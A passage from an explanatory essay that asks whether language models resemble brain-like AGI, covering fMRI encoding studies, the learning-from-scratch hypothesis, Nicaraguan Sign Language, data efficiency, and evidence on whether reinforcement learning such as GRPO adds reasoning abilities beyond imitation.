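Commenters doubted that the parts would fit together so easily. One argued that people have always been bad at joining AI subsystems by hand, and that the only approach that works is to specify very little structure and let training produce the rest, so a single network with a clever training method might arrive first. Herd had worked on two large projects to connect the components of a cognitive architecture and agreed that it had been a nightmare. But he thought a language model made this easier, because a component with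 general intelligence can work out how to use the others. Another commenter pointed out that sceptics had expected combining images and text to take more than five years, but it became standard much sooner. A sceptic replied that images had been easy because a model can treat them as more tokens to predict, which isn't true of agency.

In a later exchange with Byrnes, Herd accepted that language models on their own were approaching a limit, but he still expected AGI built around them to arrive before the strictly brain-like kind. He thought it might start below human level and improve slowly, since it would inherit the weaknesses of language models. He hoped it would happen this way because people would then have time to respond.

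Whether Herd's additions would turn a language model into Byrnes's other class, brain-like AGI, depends on which ones developers make. A store of past text serves some functions of episodic memory without changing the network or its training. Continually updating the weights, using reward and a learned critic, would change the algorithm and make it more like brain-like AGI. An agent with all four kinds of learning would still be derived from a language model, but it would operate in a way close to brain-like AGI.

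### How researchers compare a model with a brain

The identity view is a claim about existing systems, so its supporters can look for evidence in brain recordings. Cannell has pointed out that language models predict activity in the brain's language areas remarkably well. Researchers measure this with an encoding model, a formula that predicts brain activity from the numbers inside a language model.

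*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) is a recent example of the method. Volunteers hear or read language while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers run the same text through a language model, record its internal activity, and compress it to a smaller set of numbers. They include eight time-shifted copies of these numbers because blood flow lags behind neural activity by several seconds. They then use linear regression to find the weighted sum of the numbers that best reproduces the measured activity in each voxel. They apply the same weights to stories not used in the fitting and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

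This procedure doesn't train the language model on brain data, but the researchers fit the weighted sums to each person's brain activity. A high score therefore means that a simple formula can predict the brain's activity from the model's, not that a particular unit in the model corresponds to a particular neuron.

Raw scores are low even for good models, because fMRI is noisy and no model can predict noise. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the score a perfect model would get on the same data. Suppose a person hears the same story twice, and a voxel's two responses correlate at 0.25. A quarter of the variance in each response then comes from the story and the rest is noise. A perfect model would explain 25 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5. If a language model's predictions correlate with the response at 0.4, it explains 0.4² = 16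 percent of the variance, which is 16/25, or 64 percent, of the noise ceiling. Some researchers divide the correlations instead, which gives 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### The results that made the comparison famous

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, two from fMRI and one from electrodes placed on the surface of patients' brains. The best transformers predicted nearly 100 percent of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. The researchers estimated how much variance was explainable from how well other people's brain activity predicted a given person's. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not.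 Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction also shapes the brain's language system. However, some models predicted brain activity fairly well even before training, when their weights were random.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues recorded neural activity in nine epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Representations from the language model GPT-2 predicted some of the activity that occurred before a word began, which suggested that the patients' brains were anticipating the word. Activity after the word also reflected how surprising it had been. Representations that took account of the preceding context predicted the activity better than those that stayed the same wherever a word appeared.

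The evidence that the brain anticipates words is weaker than it first appeared. Neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so brain activity in response to one word already carries some information about the next. Schönmann and colleagues (2025) found the same supposed signs of prediction when they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech itself, which can't predict anything.

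### Whether the fit improves as models do

If language models resembled the brain because they had discovered its way of thinking, the fit should keep improving as they become more capable. At first it did. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that the accuracy with which models predict brain activity rises with the logarithm of model size, so each further gain requires multiplying the size again. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that a 240-fold increase in size, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, improved the correlation by about 15 percent. According to the review, enlarging a model's internal representation without improving the model can reduce the fit.

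More recent studies suggest that models gain most of the fit early. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, tracked models of eight sizes through training. The models' fit to the brain's language network grew with their grasp of grammar and was much less related to their later gains in world knowledge and reasoning. Once models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer came with a better fit. The team also found that existing models still fall short of the ceiling on more rigorous tests, despite the nearly perfect scores of 2021. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared large models with small and compressed ones and found that 3 billion weights were enough both to predict voxel responses and to reconstruct coherent text from brain scans.

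The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could barely keep a story consistent. Later models can write software and prove theorems, but their fit to the brain's language network is hardly any different. That fit seems to measure sentence processing, which people and language models both mastered some time ago, rather than the abilities that would make a system an AGI.

The language network is only one part of the brain, so the effects of reasoning might appear elsewhere. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* tests this with families of six specialised models and brain regions for six cognitive domains. At every voxel, the researchers subtract the family's average score, which removes anything that helps all six models equally. For each region, they then rank the models by how much better they predict activity inside the region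 than outside it. The paper reports that specialised models fit their corresponding brain systems better.

### Simpler explanations of the fit

The way researchers split the data explains part of the classic result. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). In one of the main datasets, people read short passages, and researchers commonly assigned sentences at random to the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. With random assignment, a formula can score well on a test sentence by matching it to sentences from the same passage in the fitting set. A feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models.

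When the researchers kept whole passages together, scores fell. Sentence length and position in the passage explained the fit of the model with random weights. Those two features and simple representations of the individual words explained most of the trained model's fit. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), by the same group, extended the analysis to the other datasets. On those, position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) did about as well as trained language models.

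A transformer's activity carries information about position and word rate, so it can predict a brain signal that depends on them even if the model shares none of the person's understanding of the text. These features don't explain the whole fit, however. The review mentions studies that remove one linguistic property from a model's representations and measure how much the fit declines, and some properties do contribute. The remaining similarity is probably real, but it is much smaller than "nearly 100 percent" suggests.

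### Transformers and the hippocampus

Some researchers have compared the calculations instead of the recordings. Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the brain in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logic devices (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The transformer's inventors, by contrast, were working on machine translation, which makes it more interesting that its central operation closely resembles an existing model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation.

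The operation is attention, the transformer's means of drawing on earlier text. Each earlier position *i* supplies a key kᵢ, which acts as a label, and a value vᵢ, which holds content. The current position supplies a query q. The network compares the query with each key and returns a mixture of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match:

output = Σᵢ softmax(q · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (Transformers also divide the scores by a constant.)

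In a classic model of associative memory, neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. If a memory links a place k with a sight v, the connections change by the product v kᵀ. After many memories the connection matrix is M = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ. When the animal returns to a place q, the network computes

M q = Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

This is the attention formula without the softmax. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2022), Whittington, Warren and Behrens developed the connection by building a transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a neuroscience model in which the hippocampus binds what an animal senses to where it is. The transformer's keys and queries came from locations, its values came from sensations, and each movement updated its representation of location. After training, it developed units resembling grid cells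 and place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at particular locations. It also performed far better than the original model.

The transformer had to be modified to produce the resemblance. An ordinary language model doesn't update its representation of position according to its movements, and it keeps its keys and values in temporary storage, whereas the hippocampus changes its synapses. There is also reason for caution about artificial grid cells. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* reports a 2022 MIT study in which very few networks developed them unless researchers had made specific, biologically implausible design choices. That study concerned a different type of network, but it shows how easily modellers can produce grid cells through their design choices.

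Neuroscientists disagree about which part of the brain a transformer resembles. In Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain*, Randall O'Reilly describes it as "a sort of puree of the brain" that blends the hippocampus with the cortex. Terrence Sejnowski, in *Are brains and AI converging?* (2024), compares the transformer's outer loop with the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, which helps generate sequences of actions and thoughts. He suggests that the basal ganglia may do something like attention. This would be an odd match on Byrnes's account, in which the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, scores thoughts by their expected reward, because attention in a pretrained language model involves no reward. One mechanism can be useful in several places, but if the transformer resembles three brain structures that work differently from one another, the resemblances must be fairly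 loose.

### Similar representations, different learning rules

Even a close match with brain recordings apparently wouldn't support the identity view, because different learning algorithms can produce similar representations. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, told The Transmitter that once an architecture is decent enough, its representations depend much more on the data and the training process. Cannell reported in 2015 that many different learning algorithms reproduce the features of the cortex when they train on suitable sensory data. He took this as proof that a single general learning algorithm could explain the cortex. But it also means that finding those features in a network does little to identify the algorithm that produced them.

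Supporters of the identity view don't claim to know the brain's learning rule either. Engineers adjust a transformer's weights by backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to a mistake. A synapse, however, seems to have access only to what is happening nearby. Millidge thinks the brain probably uses some other method, and Cannell called backpropagation biologically implausible and preferred a variant called target propagation. O'Reilly disagrees. In *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, a preprint from June 2026, he argues that the cortex learns from errors in its predictions, and that researchers have long had proposals for how neurons could do the equivalent of backpropagation.

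It is easier to agree on what the cortex learns to do. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their colleagues have proposed a model in which the upper layers of the cortex predict incoming sensations and a deeper layer compares the predictions with what arrives. They say the same principles underlie learning in modern AI, and their model makes testable predictions. Sejnowski finds prediction in three parts of the brain. The cortex may learn by predicting what comes next, which is the only one of the three that resembles the training of a language model. The basal ganglia predict reward, and the cerebellum predicts the results of movements.

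Byrnes can accept nearly all of this, because he also thinks the cortex learns by prediction. He and Cannell disagree about what turns predictions into behaviour, but the participants in these experiments were mostly listening or reading and had no decisions to make. Their recordings can't show whether a thought persists because it is a likely continuation or because the brain expects it to lead to reward. To find out, researchers would have to control the reward and compare people and models while both learn something new or make choices.

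## Learning from scratch as a dividing line

Byrnes, Cannell and Millidge all describe the brain as a large learner that starts out nearly empty, much as a transformer starts out with random weights. If they are right about the brain, the first of the four criteria can't separate brains from language models. Many psychologists and some neuroscientists disagree, and think animals are born with much of what they need to know.

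### What the hypothesis claims

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series, Byrnes defines "useless" in the first criterion as meaning that a brain part's outputs initially help the animal no more often than chance would. He thinks this is true of the whole Learning Subsystem, in which he includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and part of the amygdala. He compares all of them to memory, which is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has nothing to remember yet.

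If the brain learns from scratch, genes can still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns, so the hypothesis is different from calling the brain a blank slate. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit his hypothesis, although he doesn't think there are that many.

Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain. For example, each time a mouse wins a fight, a circuit in its hypothalamus changes in a way that makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes sees this as little more than a counter inside a ready-made circuit, rather than learning from scratch.

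A behaviour can be innate in the everyday sense and still depend on learning from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a sense of what good song sounds like but no idea how to produce it. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up singing much the same song. So the hypothesis rules out a cortex that produces useful behaviour before it has learned anything, but leaves open how much genes determine what it will learn.

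### What fits in a genome

People often support the hypothesis by comparing the information capacity of the genome with the number of synapses in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so storing even one bit for each would take almost 17,000 times as much space as the genome has.

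Zador (2019) makes a stricter estimate in *A critique of pure learning*. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons as a synapse's target takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room for such a list, and its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

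The genome therefore can't contain a list of a person's connections, but it could contain compact rules that generate useful ones. Zador thinks it does, and that most animal behaviour comes from such rules. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a network with about 600,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. A much smaller network served as its genome, taking the labels of any two neurons and outputting the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the large one's weights.

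The large network recognised 94 percent of digits as soon as the researchers generated it from a genome 322 times smaller. A network with random weights would have scored 10 percent, and a fully trained one 98 percent. A network generated from a genome 1,038 times smaller still scored 79 percent.

These ratios are far below 600,000, and recognising digits is a narrow skill. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the digit genome to set the initial weights of a network that had to learn types of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. But the experiment shows that a small genome doesn't imply a cortex with nothing built in.

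### Evidence that the cortex starts empty

Byrnes has a better argument from the uniformity of the cortex. If every region runs roughly the same algorithm, yet adults use different regions for sight, language and planning, the differences must come mainly from what each region has learned. The ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input support this, although their poorer sight suggests that the regions may not be fully interchangeable. Regions also differ in thickness and development. Byrnes regards these as different settings of one algorithm, and notes that the transition between three-layered and six-layered cortex is gradual.

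Byrnes's argument from random wiring doesn't require uniformity. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations and pass them on. He thinks granule cells connect to nearby inputs at random. Fruit flies have a similar structure, and its connections differ even between genetically identical flies. If the mixing differs between individuals, genes can't prepare the next layer of neurons to interpret the result, so that layer has to learn.

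The argument works better for the cerebellum than for the cortex. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer respond to similar things. Mixing up neighbours would then lose little information, and genes could still give the next layer a useful starting structure.

### Evidence for knowledge at birth

Zador collects examples of animals that need little or no practice. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. He also argues that evolution should favor abilities present at birth. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed.

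Byrnes can accept all these examples if the cortex isn't responsible for them. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and another, directly connected to it, that makes them run. He complains that Zador discusses learning in the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) support Byrnes's view of newborns, claiming that the human cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.

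Experiments on slightly older infants are harder to interpret. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists argue that infants have "core knowledge" of things like objects and number. In a 1985 experiment, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood. The infants looked longer at this than at a physically possible movement, as if they expected the box to still be there. But Byrnes notes that even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

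Specialised areas of the cortex raise the same problem. Zador cites the fusiform face area, which responds selectively to faces, and reports that monkeys with no experience of faces prefer them at first sight. But the monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised without seeing faces developed no face-selective areas and showed no preference for looking at faces. They did have a normal map of the visual field, so some of the cortex's organisation didn't depend on seeing faces.

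The strongest evidence against Byrnes's learning-from-scratch hypothesis is that animals whose eyes have never opened already have neurons in their visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes suggests that learning may begin before birth, perhaps with waves of spontaneous activity in the retina serving as training data. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because almost any ability found at birth could then count as learned. A commenter asked when the brain is in its starting state, since some connections are still forming while activity is already refining others.

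Byrnes replied by asking whether a future program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, could start from random settings. The commenter thought it could, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. This weaker claim is enough for AI, and it is easier to defend than the stronger one about newborns. Byrnes is quite confident of the stronger claim too, mainly because it has helped him explain so many other facts about the brain, but other people can't easily check that kind of evidence.

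### Applying the criterion to language models

A language model learns from scratch, since Byrnes's standard example of the term is a deep network with random weights. Taken literally, the criterion therefore applies to both brains and language models, so it doesn't separate them.

Whether language models learn from scratch depends on whether pretraining corresponds to childhood or to evolution. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* that training a language model is a greatly accelerated form of evolution. Zador similarly suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for how engineers train networks on labelled examples. On this view, a language model's life starts after pretraining, when it already knows a great deal, so only the brain learns from scratch.

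Some researchers liken the cortex to a language model by saying that evolution "pretrained" it. Byrnes rejects the phrase because it implies that the cortex works from the start. The comparison is also doubtful because the amounts of information differ so much. A child inherits at most 750 megabytes of genetic information. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, more than 450 times as much, and they encode facts about particular cities and programming languages. Pretraining seems to combine part of what evolution does with much of what a child learns while growing up, so classifying it as one or the other won't produce a dividing line.

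A more promising difference is what the systems learn from. A child learns from what it sees, hears and does, including what other people tell it, whereas a language model learns mostly from a record of what people have already thought and written. Nicaraguan Sign Language is the best-known case of people creating part of that record themselves rather than learning it from others.

### A language made by children

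Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Many relied on homesigns, gesture systems that a deaf person develops with hearing relatives. In 1977 a special education school in Managua expanded, and a vocational school opened in 1981. The teachers used Spanish, with little success. On the school bus and in the playground, the children signed to each other and gradually settled on shared signs, according to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, which describes another new sign language, Cena.

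Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, tested when this signing began to split events into parts and put them in order, a basic property of language. They filmed 30 deaf signers and 10 hearing Spanish speakers retelling a cartoon, then looked at descriptions of movements such as rolling down a hill, which have a manner (rolling) and a path (down). A gesture can show both at once, as the eye sees them. Languages usually separate them and put them in order, as English does in "rolling down". The table gives the proportion of descriptions that used each method. One description could use both, so the rows need not add up to 1.

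| Group | Both at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 1.00 | 0 |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Signers who joined 1984–1993 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The hearing speakers never separated manner and path in their gestures, so the children couldn't have copied the separation from them. The first signers began separating the two, and the children who came after them made it the usual method. Signers also repeated the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll", to show that both belonged to one event. The first group, adolescents by the mid-1980s, never fully adopted the later changes. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) found the same pattern in the grammatical use of space, which arose among the youngest children.

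The studies support Byrnes's claim that brains can produce grammar without grammatical data, but the children did have gestures to build on. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) investigated whether the signers' question markers grew out of the facial expressions of hearing Nicaraguans. The children also needed one another. According to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, homesigners can express manner or path alone but don't typically string the two together.

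Senghas and colleagues conclude that children have a natural tendency to break events into parts and put them in sequence. This tendency could equally be innate knowledge or a property of the learning algorithm, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows the latter.

Artificial networks can do something similar on a very small scale. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed simulated agents among coloured landmarks, gave them meaningless symbols to exchange, and rewarded them jointly for reaching their goals. The agents started with no language and developed sequences that the researchers could translate as "go to" followed by "green". As Byrnes pointed out, the agents imitated nobody, so the result doesn't contradict his claim about language models. But language models are also neural networks that start with random weights, so their training material and training signal must be what prevents them from inventing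 a language.

Even this difference is less sharp for an individual than for humanity as a whole. Most people learn a grammar from others rather than inventing one, and they learn counting, history and much else the same way. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports that adult homesigners, who are deaf and grew up without access to an established language, had not learned from watching other people that someone can believe something untrue. The first Nicaraguan signers also had no existing language to learn from, but they had peers with whom to create one. A single brain without access to other people's language may therefore fall well short of what we think of as human ability.

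### Words heard and tokens read

Children also seem to need far less data than language models. A child has heard about 100 million words by age 12 or 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times that number. If the gap is real, it suggests brains use a better learning algorithm, which would separate the two kinds of system even though both start from scratch.

The gap is much smaller for grammar. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train language models on no more than 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that on the challenge's tests, which include picking out the grammatical sentence from a pair, the first round's winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Teams that presented easier material first, as a parent might, gained little from it. However, these small models don't have a twelve-year-old's understanding of the world.

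Critics of the comparison argue that a child brings much more than words to the task. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after some 17 years of learning how objects and people move. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured the value of such background knowledge with a simple video game that players usually finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could not tell a ladder from a monster, finishing took over 20 minutes.

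The senses also supply a great deal of data. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a child receives roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in 200 million waking seconds, which takes until about age 12. That is 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits a model receives from 40 trillion tokens of training data, at around 4 bits per token. Byrnes objects that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, so visual data can't explain much of human intelligence. His objection is persuasive for general reasoning, but less so for driving.

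Evolution's contribution is harder to measure. The genome is too small to store a library's worth of information, but a small amount of the right structure can help a learner considerably. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on about 160 million tokens generated by simple simulated grids, each with its own hidden rule. When they then trained it on ordinary text, code or mathematics, it learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a network starting from random weights. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The grids contained no facts about the world, so the benefit must have come from something more general, such as practice at working out rules. Evolution might have given the cortex a similar advantage, although a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with 150,000.

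The brain's size may matter more, because larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. With 100 trillion or more synapses and only one lifetime of data, the brain would be an extreme case. Byrnes agrees that this explanation is coherent but thinks the evidence from neuroscience is against it.

Byrnes also says that the raw ratio was never his main point. He argues that no existing general-purpose learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it could use, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. If one could, he says, companies would already have taken this much easier route to self-driving cars. Critics reply that the resulting network might be too large to run in a car, and that companies have had little reason to use less data while text was cheap. Both replies plausibly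 explain why nobody has built such a system, but neither is evidence that it would work.

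## Whether capability comes from imitation or from reinforcement

Brains and language models can both start from random settings, but a language model then learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Byrnes thinks it owes nearly all its ability to imitating that writing. This is true by definition of a base model, which has had only pretraining. His claim is only in question for the models people use, which have also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

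A reader of Byrnes's March 2026 post on continual learning asked whether "LLMs" meant base models or finished ones, and why he wrote as if they learned only by imitation. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and had jumped between several beliefs. One was that finished models get their capabilities mainly from imitation. He said he hadn't argued for this in the post, didn't feel very strongly about it and hadn't defined "mainly". Another was that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. He thinks this holds no matter how much reinforcement learning comes later.

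He argued for the first belief in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026). He says reinforcement learning obviously contributes, but compares its contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest.

### How group-relative policy optimisation works

Much of the research on this question uses one training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program marks each one, and the training program compares each mark with the group's average. If attempt *i* receives reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

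Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training program then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to its advantage. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so if only 1 of the 8 attempts were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

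Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. Once a probability has moved a set distance in one round, the program removes the incentive to move it further. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Older methods train a separate network to estimate how well an attempt should go, but GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts instead.

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Davis and Recht (2025) that no method in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. This supports Byrnes, since something else has to supply the first successes. But the model can train on easier problems until it sometimes solves a harder one,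 so its initial failures don't set a permanent limit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a base model and skipped the usual stage of training on chosen examples, so nobody showed the model how to reason. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the right layout. After 10,400 steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had raised its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent.

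DeepSeek-R1-Zero also began to write much longer answers, checking its work and trying alternatives. DeepSeek's researchers describe this as the model developing new strategies by itself. But the base model's training data already included many examples of people checking their work, and the base model could already solve some of the problems, scoring 15.6 percent. The result shows that reinforcement can greatly improve performance, but not that it adds abilities the base model lacked.

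### Counting many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two by giving each model many attempts. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. If reinforcement learning raises p to 0.5, the score on a single attempt rises fiftyfold, but pass@256 only rises to nearly 100 percent. If reinforcement learning lets the model solve a problem the base model can't solve at all, pass@256 rises from zero. So the base and trained models' scores should converge as k grows if reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, and a gap should remain if it adds new abilities.

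*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The researchers used several families of models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, and gave each model the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem. The base models caught up when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts, and with more attempts they usually overtook the trained models. The table shows which problems each model in one pair solved at least once.

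| Solved by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Trained model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand attempts could sometimes guess correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. On AIME, 5 of the 6 problems they could judge had at least one valid solution. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, and the results there were similar.

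The trained model seems to stop solving some problems because it concentrates on familiar kinds of solution. In one run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues argue in *RLVR vs. Distillation* that pass@k doesn't improve because training raises accuracy on the easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones.

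Yue and colleagues also tested Magistral-Medium, a model close to the frontier in 2025. With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning helped it solve about 7 more problems on AIME 2024 and 8 more on AIME 2025, but the advantage shrank with more attempts. They left open whether the pattern would hold if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Distillation did extend what a small model could solve. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. It learned by imitation, but DeepSeek-R1 had acquired some of its skill through reinforcement. Byrnes counts such training as reinforcement learning when another company's reinforcement learning produced the reasoning, so by his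 rule this result is not straightforward evidence that capability comes from imitation.

### Whether reinforcement adds new solutions

Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that the earlier training runs had been too short. They trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that their model solved problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. Byrnes, who says he only skimmed the paper, isn't convinced. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the whole problem about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). In Byrnes's view, the trained model hasn't discovered a new kind of solution, because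 the base model could already take every step.

He is right about the steps. But by the same standard, a mathematician who finds a long proof using familiar moves has discovered nothing. It seems strained to say that the base model already had a solution if nobody could ever run enough attempts to find it by sampling. Whether reinforcement learning "adds" an ability therefore depends partly on whether one counts steps or solutions, and the two counts differ more as tasks get longer.

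Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems to test a base model with 4 billion weights and a version of it trained with GRPO. Reinforcement learning had raised the single-attempt score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4 percent of positions. The mixed system scored 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain.

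The two models therefore mostly agree, and the base model can do nearly all the writing if something else makes certain choices for it. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, it recovered 35 percent of the gain with no further help. But in answers averaging 6,217 tokens, 4 percent is about 250 choices, and each one changes the text that the base model continues.

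The experiment also tests the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model's favourite answers more probable. Byrnes cites a paper that got similar results from a base model without reinforcement learning by sampling its answers more cleverly. Zhang and colleagues tried one such method, power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It improved scores by two to four percentage points on the easier MATH-500 problems, still well short of reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. Inserting the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement also recovered much less than inserting the trained model's choice. At least for these small models and with a limit on answer length, reinforcement learning had changed which choice came first.

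Other evidence comes from questions that a model has to answer by searching. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to find the director before it knows what to search for next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model by reinforcement and another on expert demonstrations, using the same 200 training problems. With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 test questions, the copy trained on demonstrations solved 73, and the copy trained by reinforcement solved 81. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training and had no search tool, the original model and the reinforcement-trained copy both solved 84.

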